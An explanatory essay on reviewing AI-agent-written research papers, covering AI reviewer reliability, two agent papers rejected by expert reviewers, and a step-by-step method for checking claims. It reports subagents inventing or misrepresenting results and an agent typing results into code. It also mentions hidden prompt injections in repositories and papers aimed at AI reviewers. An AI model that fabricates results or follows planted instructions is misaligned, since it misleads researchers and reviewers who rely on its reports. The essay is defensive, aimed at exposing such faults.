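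### Honest pilots with little evidence

Codex avoided most fabrication partly by attempting less, which left it few gaps to fill with invented numbers. Of its papers, 87% were empirical studies, often with words like "pilot", "feasibility" or "negative" in the title. One tested whether extra text descriptions help an image classifier recognise corrupted pictures, using one pretrained model and one small set of images.

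In Li's terms, calling a study a pilot reduces the evidence its claim requires but doesn't add any support for the claim. One Codex paper, for example, used 12 items to test whether accepted answers on a programming forum still worked after software updates. If half the answers had worked, the margin of error would have been about 28 percentage points either way.

The comparison between agents can't prove that the framing reduced fabrication, because Codex may be a more careful agent that also prefers modest titles. Its 41% rate of underpowered papers is also partly due to how openly it described papers as pilots, since those papers were more likely to meet the definition of underpowered.

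The manuscript-only reviewer gave the 12-item pilot 6.30, the joint highest score of all 117 papers and well above the average for accepted human papers. Codex's two other papers on datasets and benchmarks, one about a benchmark it had failed to build, scored 6.20 and 6.30. When the review included the artifacts, each of the three papers averaged between 4.00 and 4.67.

Zhang and colleagues observe that both kinds of AI reviewer credited papers for being honest about negative results, and say that human reviewers would not count this as a strength. The claim about human reviewers is Zhang and colleagues' own judgement, because no human reviewers scored the papers for overall quality. The artifact-aware reviewers were also following a guideline that negative results with honest analysis can be significant.

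The size of the bonus is also doubtful. The nine papers with "negative" in their titles had manuscript-only scores that averaged only 0.2 points above the mean for the agent that wrote them. Codex's three benchmark papers may have scored highly partly because of their subject, since datasets and benchmarks was the best-scoring area overall.

Giving some credit for candour is good, because otherwise agents have a reason to hide failed experiments. The text-only referees in the alphaXiv experiment gave too little, objecting even to disclosed weaknesses. A reviewer can avoid giving too much or too little credit by marking separately how well the claims match the evidence and how much evidence there is. The 12-item pilot could then score high on the first and low on the second.

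### How reliable AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer can fail to reproduce even its own score. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, a news article, describes a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and his team had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, for nearly 14,000 reviews. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models managed this for only about a third. (Despite the article's title, 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not change.)

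Giving a paper the same score ten times in a row is a demanding test. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94% of the time would pass for only about 54% of papers. For at least 91.5% of the papers, the scores stayed within one point across all ten runs. AI reviewers can therefore be more consistent than people, and *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of AI reviewers disagreed with each other less than human committees did in earlier conference experiments.

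But a reviewer can be consistent without distinguishing strong papers from weak ones. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 recent models review submissions to ICLR 2027 on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample a score of 2. They also usually gave award-winning papers a 1 or 2.

Scores also change when a provider replaces its model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 82% of Guo's main sample a 3 or 4, which counts as a vote to accept, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, did so for 12%. Human reviewers were in between, at 31%. On another 183 papers, drawn at random, the share was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was one of ResearchArena's three reviewers, so the same papers might well have received lower scores with Opus 5.5 in its place.

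A model's ranking of papers is more stable than its scores. On 57 papers, the rankings by the two Opus versions had a correlation of 0.73. Guo also found that Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance, but it suggests that a current model can rank papers at least as well as an additional human reviewer.

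Different models disagree much more. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) gave 150 ICLR 2027 submissions to six AI reviewers. On a 0 to 10 scale, Claude Haiku 5.5's scores averaged 3.95 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's averaged 8.08. The correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

Leysen and colleagues also changed only each paper's statement about its use of AI. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done all the work than when it said no AI had been used. Reporting negative results openly may thus help an agent paper, but disclosing that an agent wrote it may hurt it, which gives people a reason to understate what the agent did.

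The ICML 2026 paper *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that scores can also rise when a language model rewrites the manuscripts without changing the science.

The best evidence for AI reviewers concerns the quality of their comments. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports a Harvard study by Gary King and Steven Worthington, who had Claude Opus review 124 scholarly papers that paid experts had already reviewed. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 87% of comparisons, though they judged only ten pairs. The editors judged the quality of the reviews, not whether the papers' results came from real experiments. Even an excellent reviewer who read only the paper's text could have missed the results typed into Kimi Code's program.

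## Two agent papers judged by the authors of the original studies

No human expert scored the ResearchArena papers for overall quality. Experts did review the agent-written papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. The team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished submissions to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, then had the original authors review what the agents wrote. The agents couldn't have found the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problems. Both reviewers rejected the papers.

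### Six days and $3,000

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, a Linux machine and full web access. Each could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF. The agents did all the engineering themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times. They worked around a bug that crashed sessions, which required 14 restarts for one agent and five for the other. They extended the five-day deadline by a day when both agents handed in papers that the agents' own reviewers still rated "Weak Reject". They also asked for more readable rewrites.

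The Personas agent had to find out whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, can control its personality. The TabPFN agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
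| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent would earn at least a weak accept. The median estimate was 30%, and individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Two papers with a 30% chance each would both fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections don't show that this forecast was too optimistic. The scores are more informative, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

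### From six failed signals to "no signals"

A tabular model such as TabPFN takes a table of examples with known answers and a set of new rows, and predicts the answers for the new rows without further training. A hospital might use one to predict which patients will need to return. If the patients change, the predictions can get worse without anyone noticing, because the correct answers arrive late or never. The agent had to build an alarm that goes off when accuracy has really fallen, using only the new rows and the model. The brief was to do this with a method that exploits the model's internals.

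The agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of artificial shifts in the data. With more than 100 hours left, it turned the failures into a paper with a negative conclusion. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agent argued that no such detector could exist. Nguyen summarizes the conclusion more mildly, as a claim that detectors that use the internals don't beat methods that don't. Even that claim covers every signal that could be computed from the internals, and Nguyen called generalizing from six attempts a "proof by example" fallacy.

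Six failures are weak evidence for a general rule. Suppose one in ten plausible signals works. Six independent attempts would then all fail 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If the agent's small tests would also have missed a working signal half the time, the chance rises to 74% (0.95⁶). The agents in the alphaXiv experiment made a related mistake when they treated non-significant results as proof of no effect.

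The same paper also claimed that no detector can reveal a concept shift without some correct diagnoses, and this negative claim does hold in general. In such a shift, the hospital's patients stay the same but the link between their measurements and their illnesses changes. The new rows look the same as before, so any alarm computed from them goes off just as often. This argument covers every possible detector, which a list of failed experiments can't do.

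Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues have since published their own detector, CALD, in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026). A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is the type of model that includes TabPFN. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to keep its predictions correct on a small set of labelled examples while making its predictions on the new rows differ from its earlier ones. If the new rows resemble the labelled ones, these goals conflict and the error on the labelled examples stays high. If the new rows are very different, the predictions on them can change with little effect on that error. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the error on the labelled examples is unusually low.

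CALD refutes the claim that the internals contain no useful signal, but it is weaker evidence against the milder version. Averaged over seven datasets with harmful shifts, it raised the alarm 95% of the time with the model TabICL and 77% with TabPFN. A simple rule based only on the model's confidence in its predictions also reached 95%. On seven datasets with harmless shifts, CALD correctly raised no alarm 57% of the time with TabICL and 47% with TabPFN, compared with 45% for the simple rule. Using the internals therefore helps in some cases, but not by much. Even if they had not helped at all, the agent's six attempts would not have justified its conclusion.

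### Five hand-picked traits

Africa objected mostly to the design of the Personas paper. The agent had chosen five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and trained a small change to the model's weights for each. It compared these changes with steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs. The agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but dropped two after five hours because the first gave some good early results.

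The paper gave no principled reason for the five traits, and Africa noted that the results didn't extend to ten. The main measure was the share of generated words that appeared on a word list for the trait. Africa thought this might be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words even if nothing else about its behaviour has changed.

The agent did run one demanding test, in which it gave the rival steering method the same training budget, and its main claim did not hold up. The agent reported this openly, but the result left the paper without an explanation of what changing the weights is good for.

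The original study, *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026), has a more principled design. It uses five traits from human psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), for which tests already exist. Baines and colleagues scored the models' text with an AI judge that they had calibrated against a panel validated by humans. They also found that strengthening agreeableness and conscientiousness together made a model less likely to comply with harmful requests, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones.

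Baines and colleagues also trained a control model, meant to leave all five traits unchanged. This training still changed how often the model apologised for mistakes it hadn't made, almost as much as training for agreeableness did. Some effects therefore come from the training procedure rather than the trait. Africa had criticised the agent for omitting a control trained on general data, and this result suggests that the omission was serious.

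One of the agent's findings did interest Africa. Earlier research had found that training a model on narrow harmful examples can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained a model only on the style of such misbehaviour, and the model picked up the style without the harmful actions. But Africa also suspected that the agent failed to produce harmful behaviour largely because its training sets were small and home-made. If so, this null result may only reflect weak training.

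### More caveats, less information

Africa also struggled to work out what the Personas agent had found. He called the prose "dense and heavily hedged" and said this often obscured the experiments and results. The agent's own AI reviewer had objected to "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

The agents added caveats as they revised. They reviewed their own work in fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. When a review identified a problem with the basis of the study, they usually narrowed a claim or added a qualification instead of running a better experiment. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations and thought it sometimes overstated them, but its main conclusion was still far too broad.

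The table below shows why more hedging isn't the same as better calibration. The sentences are invented, but they follow the TabPFN case.

| Version | Sentence | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated | The internals of tabular models contain no signal that reveals a harmful shift. | One signal that works |
| Hedged | Subject to the limitations below, it may be that the internals of tabular models do not generally appear to contain signals that would reliably reveal a harmful shift. | Nothing in particular |
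| Calibrated | Six signals that we computed from the models' internals revealed harmful shifts no better than the models' predictions did, mostly in tests with artificial shifts. | The same tests with a different result |

In Li's notation, the hedged sentence weakens the modal status *m* but leaves the boundary *b* at all tabular models. CALD would refute the overstated sentence, but a writer could still defend the hedged one by pointing to "generally" or "reliably". The calibrated sentence has no "may" and is more definite than the hedged version, and the evidence supports it because it covers only what the agent tested. It also gives the number of signals the agent tried, which readers need to judge the conclusion.

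### What a gate could have caught

Some faults would have been easy to prevent. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected without review. The TabPFN paper described the agent's recommended alarm differently in the main text and the appendix. The agent also claimed to beat D3M, a published detector, but it had tested its own reimplementation even though the original code was public. A script can count pages, and a checker with access to the files could compare the two descriptions or require the published code.

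Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught the problem each time, and none of these results reached a final draft.

A gate could probably also have stopped the claim about "no signals" by making the agent write about six signals instead. In its final self-review, the agent pointed out that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", but it was free to leave the claim in place, like the agents in Fei and colleagues' study. Nguyen might well have rejected the corrected paper anyway, because he already knew from experience that these signals don't work and considered the recommended alarm a copy of existing methods.

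A gate is much less useful against a poor choice of question or design. It can block a study of five arbitrary traits, but it can't supply better ones. The AI reviewers had noticed the hand-picked traits and questioned the word lists, so detection wasn't the main problem. But they listed these objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A good researcher would have recognised which objections meant starting again. Neither agent did, although each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

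It's also unclear whether the AI reviewers were good judges. They were right to reject these two papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

### What two rejections can support

A later run makes it less likely that the model or the scaffold was to blame. Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with the same limits on time and money. This agent did better at finding a dataset with a real shift. But it spent most of its budget trying out hypotheses and used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It too reported a negative finding from underpowered experiments. The study gives no score from the original authors for this paper, so the comparison rests on the researchers' own reading.

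The two expert reviewers weren't neutral. Both knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had a rival answer. Africa remarked, in a side comment he would have left out of a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper. The agent had never seen that paper, so it could hardly have met this standard. Nguyen was working on a detector that uses the model's internals, so he had a personal reason to reject the claim that such signals don't exist.

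However, their main objections don't depend on this attachment. The AI reviewers raised many of the same points without access to the original studies, and generalizing from six signals to all signals is a mistake regardless of who points it out. The human reviewers also gave the agents some credit. Africa rated the Personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality, and both human reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

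The task may have encouraged weak conclusions, because each agent had to deliver a paper and could not report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues concede that this may have led the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. They also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study.

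Kirgis and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than two research questions can support. They describe the results as early evidence that today's frontier models can't solve open-ended research questions that take weeks. "Early evidence" softens this claim without narrowing it. The five runs, two of them pilots, support only the narrower claim that two models in general-purpose scaffolds failed to answer two research questions within six days. They plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

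## How to review a machine-written empirical claim

David Africa and Viet Nguyen had worked for months on the research problems addressed in the two agent papers they rejected. Most reviewers have only a few hours and don't work on the paper's topic, so they should start with the quick checks, especially those that can end the review early.

Take an invented paper in which an agent trains a language model on questions with deliberate spelling mistakes. The abstract claims that this "typo training" "improves the robustness of language models". The evidence comes from one model and one benchmark of misspelled questions, with three seeds for typo training and three for ordinary training. The average accuracy is 81.4% with typo training and 80.2% without, and the standard deviation is 0.9 points in each group. A reviewer could take this paper through eight steps:

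1. Isolate the main claim.
2. State what evidence would support it.
3. Trace its numbers to runs.
4. Check that the code does what the paper describes.
5. Find out how many attempts the agent made and how it chose the one it reported.
6. Examine the baseline, the sample size and the uncertainty.
7. Rerun a decisive part.
8. Reword the claim or reject it.

### Before opening the files

A paper contains more statements than anyone can test, so the reviewer should pick the one readers will repeat. This is usually the boldest version of the claim in the title, abstract or conclusion, even if the results section is more careful. In this example, the claim is "improves the robustness of language models". In Li's notation, its boundary is all language models and its modal status is established fact.

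The reviewer should then write down what evidence would support the claim before studying the results, because it is easy to lower the standard after reading a persuasive results section. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, a survey by researchers mostly at MIT, recommends matching the scope of a claim to the strongest check behind it. Ding and colleagues sort these checks into tiers, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical experiments, and with human judgement and a language model's opinion near the bottom.

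Verifying a narrow claim doesn't establish a broader one. A reviewer can confirm from a log that the model scored 81.4%, but a claim about language models in general needs tests on models of different sizes and from different developers. A claim of "robustness" also needs tests of other disturbances, such as rephrased questions or irrelevant text. The paper reports none of these tests, so a reviewer can reject its claim as written without opening any files. The remaining steps test whether a narrower claim, about this model and this benchmark, is supported.

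### From the number to the code

The next step is to trace the reported number to the runs that produced it, because if no run produced it, there is no result to review. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes an interface in which a reviewer clicks on a sentence to see the claim, code path, command, log and metric behind it. Without such a tool, the reviewer has to find the six result files, confirm which group each belongs to, and recompute the averages.

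A reviewer can also use the files to check what "± 0.9" means in a table. If 0.9 were the standard error of each average instead of the standard deviation between seeds, the uncertainty about the difference would be about 1.7 times as large.

A reported number can be real and still come from a different experiment than the one the paper describes, so the reviewer also has to read the code. For typo training, the most important parts are the function that adds the spelling mistakes, the split between training and test questions, and the script that computes the accuracy. A reviewer who uses an AI model for this should treat everything in the repository as untrusted, because comments and README files can contain instructions meant to manipulate the model. *Review the Code, Not the Story* cites a report of 18 manuscripts with such hidden prompts.

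### ReAgent, an automated version of these checks

ReAgent, which a team at the University of Science and Technology of China presented in *Beyond the Text* in September 2026, automates the tracing, the code check and the rerun. It first turns each claim into a "claim contract". For the typo paper, the contract would list the method, dataset, metric, number of seeds, reported scores and the claim's location in the paper. ReAgent then reads the README, the configuration files and the main scripts, and links each item in the contract to the code that should implement it. Without running the code, it looks for missing components, settings that differ from the contract, and leaked test data.

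In ReAgent's second stage, one agent plans a test of the claim, and another sets up the software and runs the test. The second agent may correct a file path but may not change the method. ReAgent labels the outcome Matched, Mismatched, Blocked or Not Reproduced, and stores the evidence with it.

The team tested ReAgent on work by AutoSOTA, an automated research system that has released 188 repositories with reports. They set aside 92 because something essential was missing, and audited the other 96 by hand to establish the correct answers. In 28 of the 96, the code contradicted the report or had a related fault such as data leakage. The table compares how well three automated methods found these 28. Its counts are calculated from the team's published accuracy and recall.

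| Method | Repositories flagged | Faulty ones found (of 28) | False alarms (of 68) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 16 |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 47 |
| Audit adapted from Luo and colleagues | 94 | 28 | 66 |

All three methods used GPT-5.4. ReAgent was clearly the best, with 78% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 71%. About four in ten of ReAgent's flags were false alarms, so a reviewer should use a flag to decide which file to open, not as proof of a fault. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the third method, an audit that Luo and colleagues designed to find other faults, such as a biased choice of benchmarks.

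For 91% of the repositories, ReAgent agreed with the manual audit on whether running the code supported the reported results. This figure counts Mismatched, Blocked and Not Reproduced as the same answer, so it doesn't show how well ReAgent distinguishes a wrong result from a program that won't run. ReAgent was right about both the code and the results for 71% of the repositories.

The strongest argument for reading code before rerunning it comes from 33 repositories that reproduced their reported scores. Eight had a fault in the code, and ReAgent caught seven of these by reading the code. In one repository with such a fault, the report attributed a lower error to one statistical technique (propensity features), but the evaluation code used another. A successful rerun would have confirmed the number without showing that the explanation was wrong.

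A simplified rerun can also mislead. One report claimed an improvement from 99.31 to 99.42 on a detection task. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42, while Codex ran a simplified version to save computing time and wrongly concluded that the improvement was unverifiable.

The test covers repositories from only one research system, and only those complete enough to audit. ReAgent checks each paper against that paper's code and data, so a badly designed experiment can pass if the paper describes it accurately. In the typo study, ReAgent could confirm both averages without detecting that three seeds are too few.

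### Attempts, baselines and uncertainty

The reviewer next asks how many versions of typo training the agent tried and how it chose the one in the paper. If it tried eight and reported the best test score, the 1.2 points are probably inflated and need a fresh test set or a correction for selection. In this example, the logs contain only one version, which the agent chose before testing.

The reviewer should check the baseline as carefully as the new method, since the new method may score higher only because the agent put less work into the baseline. If the agent tried 20 learning rates for typo training and used the default for ordinary training, tuning alone could account for a 1.2-point gain. The reviewer should look for where the baseline code came from and how many settings the agent tried for each method.

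Even with a fair baseline, the difference may be chance. Its standard error is

√(0.9²/3 + 0.9²/3) ≈ 0.73

and the 95% interval is

1.2 ± 2.78 × 0.73 ≈ 1.2 ± 2.0

where 2.78 is the multiplier for two groups of three runs. The interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.2. If typo training did nothing, a difference at least this large in either direction would still turn up in about 18% of such experiments.

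This interval covers only the variation between seeds. All six runs used the same model and test questions, so they contain no information about how much the gain varies between models. More seeds would narrow the interval for this one model but could not justify a claim about "language models" in general.

### Choosing what to rerun

The agent whose claim is under review also produced the logs and result files. A rerun gives the reviewer evidence that the agent did not produce. Repeating the whole study is usually impractical, so the reviewer should repeat the part whose result could change the verdict.

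A reviewer can check the typo study in several ways, which take very different amounts of work. Recomputing the six accuracies from the models' saved answers tests the scoring script. Retraining one model per group tests whether the code produces roughly the reported scores. Neither check shows whether the method works, which requires training with new seeds. If the true gain is 1.2 points, a comparison with ten new seeds per group would detect it about 80% of the time.

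The reviewer should decide in advance how many seeds to run and what would count as a mismatch, because adding seeds until the interval excludes zero is another form of selection. Individual runs scatter by 0.9 points, so a new run at 80.6% doesn't contradict an average of 81.4%.

### Rewording or rejecting the claim

The table applies Li's two remedies for an overclaim, adding evidence and weakening the claim, to the typo study. It assumes that the numbers come from real runs and that the code matches the paper.

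| Evidence | The claim it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Three seeds per group, as submitted | In three runs per group, typo training scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary training with one model on one benchmark of misspelled questions (95% interval −0.8 to 3.2). These runs do not establish whether it helps. |
| Ten new seeds per group with the same averages and scatter | Typo training raised this model's accuracy on this benchmark by about 1.2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0). |
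| The same gain in many models and on several benchmarks of misspelled questions | Typo training makes language models of the kinds tested more accurate on misspelled questions. |

The first row is the claim the submitted paper supports. Li also recommends stating which stronger claim the evidence does not support. For the typo study, this could be "These results do not show that typo training improves robustness in other models or to other disturbances." This helps because people who summarise a paper tend to drop its qualifications, and a plain denial is harder to drop than a "may".

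A reviewer should ask for rewording when the experiment is sound and only the description is too strong, and should reject the paper when no run produced the reported number or when the code tested something else and the authors can't repair it. A reviewer can also reject a paper that states its claim accurately if that claim is too small. That would probably happen to the typo study at a leading conference, where an inconclusive result from six runs is hard to justify as a full paper. The reviewer could usefully advise its authors to run the missing seeds and a second model.

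### What to ask the authors for

Ding and colleagues turned their survey of research agents into a checklist of eight disclosures. They counted how many of 24 systems met the first five, and proposed the other three without such a count.

| Disclosure | Fault it is meant to expose | Minimum evidence | Systems that met it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where people intervened | Hidden human work | A list of the points | 88% |
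| Code | A run nobody can reproduce | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Seeds or execution traces | A run nobody can reproduce | Files that allow a rerun | 38% |
| How the authors checked novelty | Exaggerated novelty | The method and a sample of checks | 38% |
| Attempts and selection | Reporting only the best result | The number of attempts and the rule for choosing | 67% |
| Origin and strength of baselines | A weak baseline | The source and the tuning budget | Not counted |
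| Independence of the reviewer | A system that approves its own work | A reviewer separate from the generator | Not counted |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Choosing the question to suit the result | A timestamped record | Not counted |

Ding and colleagues want reviewers to treat these as standards of evidence, not as a checklist. A link to a repository isn't enough unless the repository includes the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result. They define a trace as a seed together with the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, so a screenshot or a selected transcript doesn't count. By this standard the 38% looks too high, because their own table lists both seeds and traces for only two of the 24 systems.

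The 67% for attempts and selection is also uncertain. When a second person recoded ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two coders agreed on this item only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for released artifacts. The checklist is still a practical basis for a letter to authors, because each missing item prevents the reviewer from completing a step.

### When artifacts are missing

Missing files are very common and often not a sign of misconduct. ReAgent's developers set aside 92 AutoSOTA repositories and classed them as unverifiable, not inconsistent, because 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model, 10 lacked the code and 3 lacked the report. In another repository, the rerun produced an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of 32.24. The trained model's file actually contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final evaluation and labelled the result Blocked. Mismatched would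 have been the wrong label, because a broken download is not evidence that the agent reported a false result.

A reviewer who lacks the files should request them and meanwhile do the checks that need only the text. For the typo study, these include comparing the claim's scope with the experiment and calculating the interval. If the files never arrive, the review should describe the result as unverifiable, and the paper should not present it as established. Accepting the result without the files would reward an agent, or its user, for deleting a damaging log instead of sharing it.

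Three verdicts are easy to confuse here:

- **Unsupported:** the evidence is available but too weak. This is the verdict on "improves the robustness of language models" when six runs are all there is.
- **Unverifiable:** nobody can inspect the evidence. If the six result files had disappeared, the 81.4% might be correct or invented.
- **False:** there is good evidence against the claim. A large test across many models in which typo training lowered accuracy would justify this verdict.

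A paper's general conclusion may still be true even if the paper misreports its experiment. If the files contain 79.4% where the paper reports 81.4%, the reported result is wrong, but typo training may still work.

### When there is time for only one check

If the code is available, the best check is probably to open the script that computes the headline number and trace its inputs back to the data. This can expose typed-in results, leaked answers and a wrong metric. In the alphaXiv experiment, an editor found serious faults this way within minutes. The manual audit of AutoSOTA also supports this check. The most common faults it found were methods that differed substantially from their description (10 cases) and data leakage (7 cases), while only one repository had typed-in results.

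A reviewer can compute the interval for the typo study in a minute with a calculator and no files, so this check is worth doing in any case. If there is no code, it becomes the main one.

### When no deterministic check exists

A deterministic check, such as comparing a number with a log, gives the same answer every time. No such check exists for whether an idea is new, an explanation is convincing or a result matters, but the reviewer can often separate out a part that a program or a search can check. For example, "Nobody has tried typo training before" can become "We found no earlier study of typo training in these two databases." Ding and colleagues similarly require a novelty check to include where the authors searched, and add that someone independent should verify a sample.

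The rest needs judgement, preferably from several qualified people who write down their reasons before seeing each other's. More rounds of AI criticism are a poor substitute. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* points out that a critic working only from the text can notice that a claim looks unsupported but can't establish whether the experiment ran correctly. Each round then improves the prose without adding evidence. AI reviewers also disagree with each other too much for their approval to settle such a question.

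An explanation, like a claim's scope, should go no further than the evidence. If the strongest support for an explanation is that three reviewers found it plausible, the paper should call it a plausible explanation. If a paper on typos says its method works "because the model learns to ignore spelling" but hasn't shown this, the authors can test that mechanism, label it a conjecture or delete it.

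### What the major venues require

Current rules make human authors responsible but leave most of these checks optional. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which applies to its 2027 conference, requires a section on AI use in every paper. Authors must disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. The policy only recommends disclosing the use of AI to draft parts of the paper or to create or edit code, although the line between editing code and implementing a method isn't obvious. A substantial falsehood from a language model counts as the authors' own ethics violation and can lead to rejection without review.

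The main track of NeurIPS (2026) requires less disclosure. Authors must describe their use of agents if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, but not if it is basic coding help. They are responsible for the entire paper, and an agent can't be an author. The conference encourages authors to submit code but tells reviewers that they need not read supplementary material. ICML's *LLM Policy* likewise expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices and supplements. A reviewer could therefore follow the rules of either conference without opening a log.

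The preprint server arXiv doesn't conduct peer review, but it now suspends authors for a year if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to non-existent papers or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. All co-authors who agreed to the submission normally share the responsibility. After the suspension, some authors must get new work through peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's computer science section, explained in a statement reproduced by FlowingData (2026) that if the authors didn't check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

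These penalties are for carelessness and falsehood, but an overclaim can involve neither. The typo paper could disclose the agent's role, cite only real work, report both averages correctly and still claim to improve language models in general. To stop it, a reviewer would have to compare the claim with the six runs.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows reviewers limited AI help, but they must disclose it and submit their original, self-written assessment alongside the final review. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in March 2026 because of how their authors had used AI in reviewing other people's work. The organisers detected this by hiding instructions in the papers they sent out for review.

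### Should machine-written papers face a stricter standard?

One argument for a stricter standard is that reviewers normally trust authors to have run the experiments they describe, but an AI agent has no reputation to lose. *FARS* holds that reviewers can't assume good faith when a paper is written by AI. Its human reviewers therefore received the code, logs and raw outputs, and their review form included an integrity audit.

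Reviewers can also no longer treat good writing as a sign of careful work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that a fluent, well-organised manuscript used to be evidence of the work behind it, but that AI can now produce one without that work. The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), which publishes arguments rather than experiments, required people to have substantially written their papers themselves, because someone else has to check any text that an author submits unchecked. They rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review, mainly on the basis of an AI-text detector, and asked for proof of compliance for another 123, including the version history from before and after the use of AI. The chairs expect such audit trails to become standard.

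The main argument against a stricter standard is that evidence doesn't become weaker because a machine gathered it. An interval from −0.8 to 3.2 means the same whoever ran the six experiments. Human papers also have the faults that reviewers look for in agents' work. Ding and colleagues cite a survey that found data leakage in 17 scientific fields. They also cite an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models, where none of the studies that could be run was fully reproducible.

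A special standard would also be hard to enforce, because reviewers would have to know who did the research, and a text detector can't show whether a person or an agent ran the experiments. The standard would give authors another reason to hide an agent's role. "Machine-written" is also a crude category, since the agents in ResearchArena differed widely in how often their papers matched their own files.

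There is a better case for holding human and machine-written papers to the same standard of evidence but varying how much reviewers check them. The typo study needs more seeds and more models whether a student or an agent ran it. But if no one can say they watched the runs, the reviewer has more reason to trace the numbers, read the code and repeat part of the experiment. The same applies when a human author can't explain where a result came from.

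If conferences required artifacts from everyone, they wouldn't have to identify the machine-written papers first. Kostakos proposes that every submission consist of a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length that a machine can verify. Models would check the experimental record, and people would judge whether the research was worth doing. ReAgent's false alarms suggest that models can't yet check the record without supervision, and a person would still have to catch any overclaim in the brief. But a conference could already require seeds, logs and the number of attempts with every empirical paper. This would take an agent's user very little effort, because the scaffold can save all three automatically.
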